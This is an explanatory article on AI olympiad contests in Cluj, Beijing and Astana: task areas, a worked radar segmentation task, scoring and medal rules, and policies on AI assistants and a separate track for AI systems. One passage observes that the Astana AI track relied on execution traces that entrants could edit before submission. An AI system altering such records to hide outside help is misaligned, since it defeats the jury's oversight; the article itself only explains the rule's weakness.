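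A task in a contest like this usually comes with a description, a set of labelled examples, a second set without labels, and a baseline. The contestant writes a Python program to train a model on the labelled examples and uploads either the model's predictions or the program itself. The contest platform (Nitro's in Cluj) then computes the metric.

IOAI, the world olympiad, asks in its *Call For Tasks* for problems that take several insights to solve completely and that reward partial solutions. A solution should run in under ten minutes on a T4, a modest graphics processor from 2018. If each run takes ten minutes, a student with 100 minutes can try at most ten ideas, and fewer once reading the task and writing code are counted. Contestants therefore have to choose their experiments carefully, and it helps to work on one task while a model for another is training.

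### The five areas

According to Dumitrescu, the education ministry named five areas: interpretability, optical character recognition, mathematical and physical modelling, computer vision, and the security of machine learning. The list begins with "such as", and there were six tasks, so either two tasks shared an area or the list is incomplete. The ministry did not name the tasks themselves, so the examples below are from other contests. Several are from *awesome ioai tasks*, a volunteer-maintained list of past olympiad problems.

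**Computer vision** is the broadest area. The input is an image, and the output may be a label for the whole image, a box around each object, a class for every pixel, or a number. In Chicken Counting, a task from Beijing, contestants had to build a model that counted the chickens in photographs of a farm. The training data included density maps, according to *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025), part of an unofficial repository of IOAI solutions. A density map gives each pixel a fraction of a chicken, such as 0.005, and the fractions add up to the total number of chickens. The model had to produce a map for each new photograph, and the judges compared its sum with the true count.

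A suitable metric for counting is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the true number. If a model counts 190 chickens where there are 200, and 55 where there are 50, its error is (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5. This metric doesn't depend on where the model places the chickens, but the maps are still useful in training because they mark what the network should count. The usual method is a convolutional network, often pretrained.

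**Optical character recognition (OCR)** turns a picture of text into text. It is part of computer vision, but it needs its own metric and method because the output is a string whose length the program doesn't know in advance. The usual metric is the character error rate, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. If a model outputs "Ciuj-Napca" for "Cluj-Napoca", one letter is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

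The training labels give the text but normally not the position of each letter. A common solution is to cut the picture into narrow vertical strips and have a network predict a letter or a blank for each strip. The program then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so C C _ l u u j becomes "Cluj". During training, it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that produce the correct text, so nobody has to mark where the letters are.

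dillionlim, in *DSTA BrainHack TIL-AI 2025*, describes an OCR task from another contest, in which the documents were noisy and had varied fonts and layouts. Romania's 2025 national round had a task on classifying Byzantine musical notation. That was probably simpler, since a program that only has to name a symbol doesn't need to work out how many there are.

**Mathematical and physical modelling** starts from measurements of some process. The output is usually a set of missing or future values. One task on the volunteers' list involves a pendulum for which some data points are missing. A student could train a neural network on the remaining points, but it is easier to use the physics. For small swings with a little friction, the angle at time t is approximately

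θ(t) = A e^(−γt) cos(ωt + φ)

and the student only has to find four numbers: the size of the first swing A, the friction γ, the speed of the oscillation ω and the starting point φ. A few dozen measurements may be enough. The formula also remains usable after the last measurement, where a neural network can be far off.

The usual metric is the root mean square error, which penalises large misses more than small ones. For errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees it is

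√((1² + 1² + 4²) / 3) ≈ 2.4

while the plain average is 2.

**Interpretability** is about why a model gives the answers it does. The input includes a trained model as well as data, and the output is an explanation. In Borrowing, a task from a national selection, students had to explain credit scores. This is easy if the model is a logistic regression, because it adds up each feature's weight times its value. If an applicant's income adds 1.2 to the sum and their unpaid debts subtract 2.0, the debts are the main reason for the refusal.

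A neural network doesn't split up so neatly. A common method is to cover part of the input and see how the output changes. Suppose a network gives a 0.90 probability that a photograph shows a fox. Covering the fox's head lowers the probability to 0.20, while covering the grass lowers it only to 0.88, so the network relies on the head. A metric for such tasks has to test whether the explanation is true of the model, since a false one can sound just as plausible. For example, the judges can remove the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes.

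A Beijing task called Pixel was similar but used images. According to *IOAI 2025 Day 2* (2025), from an IOAI solution repository, contestants received photographs of wild animals and a copy of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. For each photograph they had to find a rectangle, covering at most 6.25 per cent of the image, in which CLIP could still recognise the animal. The best crop for CLIP might be a patch of stripes rather than the face, which someone who knows animals would probably choose.

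**Security of machine learning** deals with models that somebody may try to mislead or tamper with. The input can be data that an outsider has partly altered, or a model that may be unsafe, and the output is a verdict on each item. In other tasks, the contestant must train a model that stays accurate when its inputs are unreliable. The usual methods are to train on both clean and altered examples and to look for inputs that differ from the normal data.

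The metric has to count false alarms, because a detector that flags everything catches every altered example but is useless in practice. If the metric averages the percentage of altered examples caught and the percentage of clean examples passed, this detector scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50 per cent, no better than random guessing. Defences also tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a good task measures that as well.

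### Computers and permitted libraries

In their announcements, the Cluj organisers did not describe the contestants' computers or list the libraries (collections of ready-made code) that contestants could use. The structure IOAI announced for Cluj covered the two days of practical tasks but probably not the equipment.

IOAI published much more about Beijing. Each contestant worked on a laptop from the organisers and connected to a graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory. They wrote their programs in a Jupyter notebook, a web page for running code piece by piece, and could also use two common editors. Students had a 90-minute practice session before the first contest day to get used to the system.

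The environment used Python 3.12.7, and contestants could not install any libraries of their own, according to IOAI's repository of the tasks. What they had was fairly complete:

- PyTorch for neural networks, with an add-on for images
- scikit-learn for classical machine learning
- XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which build decision trees one after another so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones
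- the transformers library for language models
- pandas and NumPy for handling data, and several libraries for drawing charts

TensorFlow and Keras, the best-known alternatives to PyTorch, were not available. A student who had learned only those two had to switch before the olympiad.

Contestants could open a few websites, mainly the documentation of these libraries, but could not log in or post questions. They also could not download models, so they had only the pretrained models that came with the libraries or with a task.

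### A radar task from start to finish

Radar, the first task in Beijing, is an example of how contestants work. A team from Peking University wrote it. The Radar page in the IOAI solution repository's *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025) describes the problem and the solutions contestants found, and the official repository also has a reference solution.

Each example consists of six images from a radar feed. The contestant's model must classify each pixel as background, wall or human. *Radar-Based Human Detection with ERASENet*, a solution on a personal website, seems to use the same data. The page does not name the olympiad, but its examples also have six radar images and its scoring rule is similar. Its images have 50 rows for distance and 181 columns for angle.

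The table gives a possible plan for a 100-minute slot like those in Cluj. The times are invented. The scores are real but come from several teams, on a scale where the baseline gets 0 and the top score is 100.

| Step | Minutes | Score in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Read the task and the metric | 10 | |
| Run the baseline | 5 | 0 |
| Split the data | 10 | |
| Train a small network | 20 | 37 |
| Train a larger network | 20 | 82 or more |
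| Study the errors, change the penalty, retrain | 25 | 98 or more |
| Check and submit | 10 | |

**Reading the metric.** A model earns 1 point for each background pixel it gets right and 50 points for each wall or human pixel. The judges divide the total by the maximum possible:

score = (correct background + 50 × correct wall or human) / (all background + 50 × all wall or human)

Suppose that 181 of the 9,050 pixels, or 2 per cent, are wall or human. The maximum score is then 8,869 + 50 × 181 = 17,919. A program that answers "background" everywhere is right for 98 per cent of the pixels but scores only 8,869 / 17,919 ≈ 0.49. Spending ten minutes on this calculation is more useful than an extra training run, because everything that goes wrong later involves the factor of 50.

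The baseline earns no points, but running it and submitting the result shows that the data loads, the output has the right format and the platform accepts it. Doing this early leaves time to fix any mistakes. In Beijing, contestants could also see the baseline's raw score and the highest raw score so far, but not who had reached it. The gap between these scores helps a student decide whether to continue with a task or move on to another.

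**Splitting the data.** The student puts aside perhaps a fifth of the labelled examples as a validation set. Choosing them at random can go wrong if the examples come from continuous recordings, because neighbouring examples are almost identical and one will often land in the training data and the other in the validation set. The student should then keep each recording in a single set.

**Choosing a model.** The standard choice for labelling pixels is a U-Net, a convolutional network in two halves. The first half, the encoder, shrinks the picture in steps, usually halving the height and width each time, so 50 × 181 becomes 25 × 90, then 12 × 45, then 6 × 22. At the smallest size, each position summarises a large part of the scene, which helps the network tell a wall from a person. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the picture again, using shortcuts from the encoder to recover fine detail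 that would be lost.

The size of the network greatly affected the score. The Australian contestants scored 37 points with two steps in each half and 0 with four. Many countries scored 82 or more with three steps and 512 channels at the smallest size (a channel is one number that the network computes for each position). Such a network has about 7.7 million weights if the number of channels starts at 64 and doubles at each step.

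Oddly, a bigger network did worse than the baseline. The write-up's tentative explanation is that the metric is lopsided, so a network that learns to label doubtful pixels as background is penalized very little in training but heavily in the score. This makes sense, although the largest network may also have needed more training. It is hard to tell which explanation is right with only one result for each size.

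**Finding the errors.** The student now draws the predicted map next to the correct one for a few validation examples and counts the mistakes by type. In the example with 181 wall and human pixels, suppose the network finds 120 of them, misses 61 and makes no mistakes on the background. Its accuracy is 99.3 per cent, but its score is (8,869 + 50 × 120) / 17,919 ≈ 0.83. All its errors are missed pixels, so the network labels too few pixels as wall or human.

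A short calculation shows how cautious it should be. Let p be the probability that a certain pixel is human and 1 − p the probability that it is background. The answer "human" earns 50p points on average and the answer "background" earns 1 − p. "Human" is the better answer when

50p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/51 ≈ 0.02

An ordinary network picks the most probable class, so it labels a pixel "human" only when p is above 0.5. It loses points on all the pixels in between.

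**Improving the model.** Many teams solved this by changing the penalty in training so that background pixels counted 50 times less than the others. In PyTorch this takes one extra setting. With the new penalty, the network no longer learns p but

q = 50p / (50p + 1 − p)

which passes 0.5 exactly when p passes 1/51. A pixel with a 10 per cent chance of being human now gets q ≈ 0.85, and the network marks it as human. Teams that made this change kept the same U-Net and scored 98 points or more.

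In the invented example, the new network might find 175 of the 181 pixels but wrongly mark 200 background pixels. Its accuracy falls from 99.3 to 97.7 per cent while its score rises from 0.83 to 0.97, so a student who judged by accuracy would discard the better model.

A student who has no time to retrain can instead have the program multiply the old network's probabilities for wall and human by 50 before it picks the largest. In theory this gives the same decisions as retraining, as long as the network's probabilities are about right.

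The ERASENet page includes a log of a training run with a weighted penalty. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epoch | Training penalty | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.03 | 0.731 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.967 |
| 14 | 0.44 | 0.973 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.963 |

Between epochs 14 and 30 the penalty continued to fall but the validation score got slightly worse, a mild case of overfitting. The right version to submit was therefore the one from epoch 14. The student can only do this if the program saves the network along the way. On the test data, that version scored 0.939. (These are raw scores, so they are not comparable with the points in the earlier table.)

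### How attempts fail

The score fell from 0.973 in validation to 0.939 on the test data. Choosing the best of 30 versions makes the validation score a little too high, as explained for the X-rays, but this probably accounts for less than a third of the drop, because the other scores in the log after epoch 6 are within about 0.01 of the best. More likely, the test data was somewhat different, or the validation examples were too similar to the training examples.

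The second possibility is a form of **data leakage**, where the model has information in training that it will not have in the test. In another common form, a column gives away the answer. If hospital staff filled in a field called "date of operation" only for patients with a tumour, a model can get a perfect score without using the X-ray. Contestants can recognise leakage by an excellent validation score followed by a much lower score on the platform.

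The solution to an urban heat contest in *Beat the Baseline in Under 10 Minutes* (Juliuss, 2026) scored 0.55 in its own validation and 0.39 on the public leaderboard. With map data, a frequent cause of such a gap is a random split that puts neighbouring points in both the training and validation sets, so the model can copy the temperature of a nearby point. The leaderboard locations may also have been harder to predict. A student who finds such a gap should check the split before trying another model, because a faulty validation set makes every later comparison unreliable.

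**Overfitting to the leaderboard** is harder to notice. In Beijing, the score students saw after each submission came from the organisers' validation data, not the test set. As with the fifty X-ray models, a student who keeps the best of many submissions is partly selecting for luck. The visible score rises with each new best, and the harm to the test score appears only after the contest.

The ranking can change a lot at that point. Mafat_Challenge (2020), in *MAFAT Radar Challenge*, warned participants in a contest on telling humans from animals by radar that the runner-up in the organisers' first contest had not been in the top ten on the public leaderboard.

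Romania's national selection in 2025 had a live leaderboard, according to IOAI. A live leaderboard may tempt students to chase small differences that are mostly noise. In Beijing, only people outside the hall could see the full ranking. In either case, students' best protection is to rely on their own validation set as well and to ignore improvements small enough to be due to chance.

The mistake in Radar is using **the wrong metric**. The training penalty falls and accuracy is above 99 per cent, but the points hardly move. A contestant can easily misdiagnose this as a network that is too small and spend an hour on bigger ones. The remedy is to write the contest's metric as a function at the start and print it after every epoch, as the ERASENet program did.

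**Running out of time** can happen in two ways. In Pixel, the program had to process 700 test images in under 8 minutes, which is about 0.7 seconds per image. The images were 224 pixels wide and high, so the largest square crop allowed was 56 × 56, and there are 169 × 169 = 28,561 places to put it. Suppose CLIP can check 500 crops a second:

| Distance between crops | Crops per image | Time for 700 images |
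|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 28,561 | 11 hours |
| 8 pixels | 484 | 11 minutes |
| 10 pixels | 289 | 7 minutes |

The 8-pixel version is too slow, but a student who tests it on only ten images may not notice, because that test takes about ten seconds. The full run would take 70 times as long. A better program would first try a few widely spaced crops and then search only around the most promising one. It should also finish well within the time limit, because the judging computer may be slower than the student's.

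A contestant can also lose work by starting a long training run too late. In Beijing there was no extra time for training after the contest ended, so a half-trained network that the program had not saved was useless. The radar log suggests that students can often stop early with little loss in score. After 6 of the 30 epochs, the score was within 0.007 of the best.

### Did the students create ChatGPT?

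Miron did not mean his remark about creating ChatGPT literally. He also said the contestants build their models "from scratch".

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six calculations per weight for each token of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT, has 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens:

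6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ calculations

A good graphics processor with 24 GB of memory might manage 50 trillion calculations a second in practice, so training GPT-3 on it would take about 200 years. The model would not fit in its memory anyway, since the weights alone take up 350 GB at two bytes each. Today's models need far more computing than GPT-3 did.

In five hours, the same processor can do about 9 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Another rule of thumb recommends 20 tokens of text per weight, so training a model with N weights takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² calculations. The student could therefore train a model with some 87 million weights, about 2,000 times smaller than GPT-3. It would produce mostly grammatical sentences but be far less capable than ChatGPT. The student would also need 1.7 billion tokens of text and would have no computing time left for the other two tasks.

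"From scratch" is a more reasonable description, depending on what it means. A contestant who trains a U-Net for Radar starts with random weights, so all of the model's training happens during the contest. The student still builds it from PyTorch's ready-made parts and doesn't write the code that calculates how to adjust the weights. Some tasks require a fresh start, such as one on the volunteers' list in which students had to build a coin detector from scratch.

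This was not a general rule at IOAI 2025. Contestants could use the pretrained image networks that came with PyTorch's add-on, though these would not have helped much in Radar, because they take three colour channels and the radar data has six images of a quite different kind. At least three of the six tasks involved a pretrained model. Chicken Counting had one in its baseline, and Pixel supplied CLIP. In Concepts, students had to choose hints from a list so that a language model could guess a secret word. They could use pretrained language models with fewer than a billion weights, according to the Concepts page in the IOAI solution repository's *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025). One of the page's examples, OPT-125m, has 125 million weights, so it is not much bigger than the model a student could train in five hours, but it was trained on far more text.

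It is not known whether Cluj had a similar rule. Miron's phrase "from scratch" and Dumitrescu's report that contestants designed and trained their own models both suggest that they trained everything themselves. Neither statement rules out pretrained models, since adapting one to a new dataset also involves design and training. The syllabus for the Romanian selection includes pretrained models, which would be strange if the contest banned them altogether.

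The ministry's list of areas, which includes interpretability, is another reason for doubt. An interpretability task needs a trained model, and the simplest way to provide one is to hand it out with the data. The organisers could instead have asked students to train a small model and then explain it, but that would have taken up a good part of the 100 minutes.

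## Scoring submissions and awarding medals

The six tasks in Cluj were worth 600 points in total, and the winner scored 323, according to RKB. In their announcements, the organisers did not explain how they turned the quality of a model into points.

The formula below is the one IOAI used in Beijing in 2025, which is the closest model for the scoring in Cluj. IOAI said in December 2025 that the Cluj contest "follows the IOAI structure". Under IOAI's *Regulations of the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), regional olympiads can choose their own format, but IOAI advises them to distribute awards as it does. Cluj may have used a different formula, and the rules for Astana may also differ in detail.

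### From a raw score to points

The metric gives each submission a raw score, such as an accuracy of 75 per cent. Raw scores from different tasks can't simply be added together, because 75 per cent may be excellent on one task and poor on another. IOAI therefore rescaled them:

points = (submission − baseline) / (maximum − baseline) × 100

The maximum is the larger of two numbers:

- 0.9 times the raw score of the scientific committee's own, nearly optimal solution
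- the highest raw score that any contestant reached

Suppose the baseline has an accuracy of 60 per cent and the committee's solution 95 per cent. The first number is then 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. The points for a submission with 75 per cent depend on how well the best contestant did:

| Best contestant | Maximum | Calculation | Points for 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85.5 | 15 / 25.5 | 58.8 |
| 90 | 90 | 15 / 30 | 50 |

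The committee's number stops a weak field from earning full marks. In the first row, the best contestant gets only 78.4 points. The contestants' number caps scores at 100. Without it, a student who reached 97 per cent would get 145 points. The factor of 0.9 makes some allowance for students having a few hours when the committee had much longer.

A task can have several subtasks, and a contestant's score for the task is the sum of the subtask points, rounded to two decimal places. The formula gives a negative number for a submission worse than the baseline. But the oversized Australian network for Radar got 0 points, so the organisers apparently did not deduct any.

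The formula only works for metrics where higher is better, so the task author must first convert an error, such as the average miscount of chickens, into a score. Suppose the baseline has an error of 15 and the committee's solution has an error of 5. If the author subtracts the error from 20, the committee's number corresponds to an error of 6.5. If the author subtracts it from 100, the committee's number corresponds to an error of 14.5, which is hardly better than the baseline. The two versions rank the submissions on this task identically but can give them very different points.

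### How a third student can change the order of two others

Because the maximum depends on the best contestant, one excellent submission lowers everyone else's points on that task. This can reverse the order of two students in the overall ranking. Suppose Ana's accuracy on the task above is 80 per cent and Boris's is 75. On a second task, Ana gets 40 points and Boris gets 58.

| Best contestant on the first task | Ana's total | Boris's total |
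|---|---|---|
| 80 (Ana herself) | 78.4 + 40 = 118.4 | 58.8 + 58 = 116.8 |
| 90 (a third student) | 66.7 + 40 = 106.7 | 50 + 58 = 108 |

Ana and Boris submitted the same work in both cases. The third student's result stretched the scale of the first task, so Ana's lead there was worth fewer points. A fixed maximum would avoid this, but the committee would have to guess in advance how well the students could do. IOAI (2026) planned to rank the AI systems that attempted the Astana tasks separately, on a scale set by the best AI result, so a strong system could not lower the students' points.

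The winner in Cluj scored 323 points, an average of about 54 per task. If the organisers used the Beijing formula, the average was probably this low either because different students were best on different tasks or because even the best students stayed well below the committee's solutions. The total isn't enough to tell which, but the second would not be surprising with only 100 minutes per task.

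### When half a percentage point is worth 50 points

The formula works badly when the baseline is good. Suppose the baseline has an accuracy of 88 per cent, the committee's solution 95 and the best contestant 89. The committee's number is again 85.5, which is below the baseline and so has no effect. The maximum is 89, so the whole scale from 0 to 100 points covers one percentage point of accuracy. A student with 88.5 per cent gets 50 points.

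That difference is smaller than the effect of chance. If a model has a true accuracy of 88 per cent, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test items varies by about

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010

or one percentage point either way. Half a point of accuracy is only five test items.

Comparing two models on the same items is somewhat more reliable, because both models get the easy items right. But suppose they differ on 61 items, and one model is right on 33 of these and the other on 28. This is like tossing a coin 61 times and getting 33 heads. If two students' models were equally good and differed on 61 items, luck alone would separate the students by at least five items, or 50 points, about 60 per cent of the time.

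If the best submission only matches the baseline, the maximum and the baseline are both 88, so the formula divides by zero. A jury would then presumably step in.

Task authors can avoid most of this. The simplest correction is to apply the factor of 0.9 to the committee's improvement over the baseline instead of its whole score. The committee's number is then

88 + 0.9 × (95 − 88) = 94.3

and the student with 88.5 per cent gets 8 points while the one with 89 gets 16. Chance still moves a score by about 16 points, which is too much, but the two students are no longer 50 points apart.

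A weaker baseline also helps, though less than it seems to. With a baseline of 50 per cent, the same two students would get 98.7 and 100 points. That is fairer, but anyone whose easy solution scored 88 per cent would get 97 points, so the task would hardly distinguish between students. A harder problem is better, where the committee's solution scores far above any simple one. In the first example, where the scale runs from 60 to 85.5, chance moves a score of 75 per cent by about 5 points.

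More test items reduce the effect of chance only slowly, because the sampling error falls with the square root of the number of items. Cutting it from one percentage point to a tenth of a point takes 100,000 items instead of 1,000.

A different metric can leave more room for improvement without any new data. In the Radar example, a program that answers "background" everywhere has an accuracy of 98 per cent, which leaves two percentage points for improvement. The same program scores 0.49 on the weighted metric, which leaves about half the scale. This works only if the test set contains enough of the rare items. With only 20 tumours among the X-rays, finding one more changes the share found by five percentage points.

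Authors can also check a task before the contest by training the same program several times from different random starting weights. If its accuracy ranges from 88.3 to 89.1 per cent, a difference of half a percentage point should not decide a medal.

### The visible and the hidden leaderboard

The live ranking in Beijing, which IOAI called Leaderboard A, used the validation set. Final scores came from the hidden test set, so students gained nothing by overfitting to the visible scores.

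Contestants could see their own scores, the baseline's score and the highest score so far, but these were not quite enough to work out their points. In the first example, a student with 75 per cent who knows that the baseline has 60 and the best contestant 80 would calculate 15/20, or 75 points. The real figure is 58.8, because the committee's solution sets the maximum, and IOAI did not list the committee's score among the figures contestants could see. If another student then reaches 90 per cent, the first student's points drop to 50.

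After the contest, team leaders received their own students' raw and normalised test scores on paper. IOAI recommended that they not share them with other teams until the closing ceremony. Spectators who had followed Leaderboard A may therefore have been wrong for several days about who had won medals.

It is not known whether the platform in Cluj had two leaderboards. Romania's 2025 national selection ran on Nitro's platform with a live leaderboard, so contestants in Cluj may have seen more of the ranking than those in Beijing did.

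### Appeals

Although a computer calculates the scores, which leaves little to argue about in the marking itself, the test set can contain wrong labels, a program can crash on the judging computer, and a student can lose half an hour to a network failure. On a task as badly scaled as the one with a baseline of 88, five wrong labels could change a score by 50 points.

In Beijing only team leaders could submit appeals. They could do so as soon as a contest day ended, and the deadline for both days was 11:00 on 7 August. The international jury reviewed each appeal and could ask the leader for more information or call a meeting, possibly with the student. It then reported its decisions to the General Assembly. An appeal could lower a score as well as raise it, which probably discouraged weak appeals. Leaders could not appeal twice about the same issue.

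One appeal can affect every contestant's score. If the jury corrects wrong labels, it has to recalculate all the scores. If it disqualifies the best submission on a task, the maximum may fall. In the first example, this would raise the student with 75 per cent from 50 back to 58.8 points.

The IOAI jury that handles appeals also scores the solutions and produces the ranking, so it reviews its own work. CEOI's *Regulations* let a team leader who disagrees with the evaluation appeal to the General Assembly of team leaders. These leaders did not do the scoring, but their own students are competing for the same medals. The General Assembly takes the final decisions on anonymous results, which reduces this conflict of interest, though a leader may still recognise their own students' scores. IOAI's arrangement seems better for a contest where disputes are often about datasets and code, because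 its jury knows the tasks and team leaders cannot be members of it.

The organisers in Cluj did not say who heard appeals. If the contest was held on 16 and 17 July, they had at most about a day before the gala on the 18th to settle any dispute about the second day.

### Where the medal boundaries fall

Half of the official contestants in Cluj received medals, in a ratio of one gold to two silver to three bronze, RKB reports. One half divided in this ratio is one-twelfth gold, one-sixth silver and one-quarter bronze. IOAI used the same fractions in Beijing, and CEOI uses them for the informatics olympiad. Both define the boundaries as follows:

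- The gold boundary is the highest score at which at least one-twelfth of all contestants get gold.
- The silver boundary is the highest score at which at least one-quarter get gold or silver.
- The bronze boundary is the highest score at which at least one-half get a medal.

"At least" means fractions are rounded up. One-twelfth of 94 contestants is 7.8, so eight get gold. One-quarter is 23.5, so 24 get gold or silver, which leaves 16 silver medals. One-half is 47, so 47 get a medal, which leaves 23 bronze medals.

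These numbers assume no ties at the boundaries. If the eighth and ninth contestants had the same score, both would get gold, and there would be nine gold and 15 silver medals. Ties should be rarer than in an informatics olympiad because the points have two decimal places.

The result also depends on who counts as a contestant. CEOI includes guest countries and a second team from the host country. For Cluj, the possibilities are:

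| Contestants counted | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, RKB's figure | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| 94, UOI's figure | 8 | 16 | 23 |
| 126, if there were also eight full guest teams | 11 | 21 | 31 |

IRCAI reported 98 students at IAIO in Ljubljana, while uoi.ua's *IAIO 2026* (2026) lists 95. Under these rules, 98 contestants would mean nine gold medals and 95 would mean eight.

Delegations and the press have reported only some of the medals awarded in Cluj. Ukraine won two gold medals, according to UOI, and Romania won one gold and seven silver, according to Dumitrescu. RKB reports one bronze for Slovakia and none for Czechia. For 94 contestants, the rule would give eight gold, 16 silver and 23 bronze medals, so these reports account for three of the gold, seven of the silver and one of the bronze. They are consistent with the rule but cover too few medals to test it.

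IOAI also gives an honourable mention to any contestant without a medal if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half of the contestants scored higher. CEOI gives no honourable mentions. UOI lists no award for the other two Ukrainians, so Cluj may have followed CEOI, or the two may have missed the threshold.

The boundaries are less precise than two decimal places suggest. If chance moves the score on each of six tasks by about 5 points, it moves the total by about

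√6 × 5 ≈ 12 points

The last gold medallist and the first silver medallist may well be closer together than that. Any boundary has this problem, and the best remedy is better-scaled tasks. Because the boundaries are relative, a medal shows a student's place in that year's field rather than a fixed level of skill, so gold medals from Cluj and Astana are not directly comparable.

### Why team rankings are secondary

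In Beijing, medals depended only on a student's total in the individual contest. The three best students also received trophies, and teams could win trophies in a separate team challenge.

Students in Cluj competed individually, so a team ranking could only combine their personal results. UOI reports that Ukraine came second in the team ranking, but not how the organisers calculated it. The order of countries can depend on the method, as the table shows for Ukraine and Romania. The table assumes that Romania entered two teams of four, as it probably did.

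| Method | Ukraine, 4 students | Romania, 8 students | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gold medals | 2 | 1 | Ukraine |
| Number of all medals | 2 | 8 | Romania |
| 3 points for gold, 2 for silver, 1 for bronze | 6 | 17 | Romania |
| The same points per student | 1.5 | 2.1 | Romania |

Counting all medals favours the host, because it had twice as many students. Counting only gold medals ignores seven Romanian silvers. Points per student are fairer, but making a gold medal worth exactly one and a half silvers is arbitrary. Adding up the students' contest scores would avoid that choice but would give a single outstanding student a lot of weight, since four students would need to average almost 81 points to match the winner's 323.

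News reports can also make an individual medal look like a team result. Teraz.sk's *Stredoškoláci zo Slovenska uspeli na olympiádach v umelej inteligencii* (2026) credits the Slovak team with a bronze medal, but the medals in Cluj were individual, so one of the Slovak students won it.

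## AI assistants in the contest and AI systems on the same tasks

Contestants in Cluj wrote Python code and trained small models, and AI systems now do both well. Organisers of such a contest have to decide whether students may use AI assistants. They can ban the assistants or give every student the same limited one. Letting students bring their own would favour those who can pay for the strongest.

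The Cluj organisers did not announce their rule on AI assistants. When Miron said that the students don't use ChatGPT, he was describing the kind of work they do, not a contest rule. Burloi's advice on using AI sensibly was about homework. IOAI had announced that Cluj would follow its structure, and it supplied an assistant at its own olympiad in 2025, so the students in Cluj may have had one too.

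A contest that bans AI assistants can still allow other help. The Australian Informatics Olympiad is open-book, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *2025 AIO Rules and Requirements*. Students can bring textbooks and printed source code, but they may use only text editors, programming environments and command-line shells as software.

Without an assistant, students who know the libraries well have an advantage. A student who forgets PyTorch's order for image dimensions may spend several minutes working it out from the error message. To enforce a ban, the organisers have to control the computers as well as the network, because a small language model can run on an ordinary laptop without a connection. They also have to switch off the assistants built into many code editors.

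Students benefit more from a supplied assistant if they ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. It also helps those who understand a problem but make coding mistakes, and those who struggle to read English documentation.

### One weak assistant for everyone

In May 2025, IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025) announced that students at the Beijing olympiad would have ChatGPT 4o for improving their code, finding bugs and asking questions. IOAI excluded DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, and anything more advanced, because it considered them too powerful for the olympiad's educational aims. By August, IOAI had switched to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller, cheaper and weaker model than ChatGPT 4o, and the final rules limited contestants to 4,000 tokens per query.

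Yova Kementchedjhieva, who teaches at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and sits on IOAI's scientific committee, explained in the university's article *Inside the 2025 International Olympiad of AI* (2025) that the committee wanted to keep participants from asking the assistant to solve a whole task. Participants were supposed to use it to look up documentation, find errors and get explanations.

Four thousand tokens are about 3,000 English words, which is enough for a function, an error message and a question, but a long task description with its baseline code may not fit. A student could get around a limit on each query by sending the task in pieces. IOAI apparently limited total use as well, since MBZUAI reports that the AI budget was smaller on the second day than on the first.

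IOAI also left out AutoML libraries, which do part of the contestant's job by automatically trying many models and settings. It removed GitHub and Stack Overflow, where programmers share code, from the list of permitted websites, partly because students could have used them to bring in code from the preparatory round at home.

Organisers who supply an assistant still have to keep out all the stronger ones, so supervision is no easier. In Beijing, IOAI banned every other chatbot and code assistant and could disqualify students who broke the rules. The committee also penalised two contestants for a much simpler form of cheating, a chat during a bathroom break. An assistant that runs on the contest platform may fail when the platform does. Network trouble in Beijing delayed the contestants' jobs on the first day, and the organisers had to extend the contest.

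MBZUAI reported in September 2025, when Abu Dhabi was still the host, that the committee planned to block all internet access at the 2026 contest except to an AI assistant. It is not clear whether this was done in Astana. The slides from IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026), held on 30 June, list "LLMs" (large language models) and "Allowed Websites" as headings in the technical appendix to the contest rules, with no text under either. IOAI therefore had some rule about language models, but the slides do not show which model, if any, the students could use.

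The limited assistant will be harder to justify each year. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and students have much better models at home. If organisers keep it, they will partly be testing how well students cope with an outdated tool, but a newer model may solve the tasks itself.

### The separate contest for AI systems

In Astana, IOAI also ran the IOAI² AI Models Track, a contest for AI systems on the students' tasks. An "AI system" here is a model with the software that lets it write and run code, and it may consist of several agents working together. The systems had two six-hour sessions, on 4 and 6 August, with three tasks in each. IOAI released each set of tasks to the entrants when the students' round began, so neither group could have practised on them.

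A system could make up to 50 submissions per task. Submissions were scored on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and each was supposed to run in under 30 minutes. Fifty 30-minute runs would take 25 hours back to back, so a system could use all its attempts only if its programs were much faster or several ran at once.

According to IOAI's *AI Model Track*, a human operator could start the system with a short prompt from IOAI. If the system stopped, the operator could enter a second prompt, also from IOAI, to make it continue. Operators could watch the output and restart a failed service, but they could not correct or improve anything. The system had to submit its own solutions and write a short technical report on each problem within 30 minutes of the end of the day. IOAI promised to publish these reports.

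The systems ran on the entrants' own computers, where IOAI could not see whether anybody helped. It therefore asked for execution traces, timestamped records of the model's inputs and outputs, the tools it used and the results of its code. Entrants had to submit these in the weeks after the contest, and the jury would check them confidentially. This check is weaker than watching a student's screen, because the entrant has time to edit the record. If the model is public, the jury can also try to reproduce the result.

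Entrants could not withdraw after taking part, but they had 48 hours after seeing their scores to choose a pseudonym, which made them ineligible for medals. A company could use this to keep its name off a bad result, but the result stayed in the ranking. Each organisation could enter up to three systems. The first was free and additional ones cost €25,000 each, though sponsors got two free. Large companies could enter more systems than small ones because each department under its own vice-president counted as a separate organisation.

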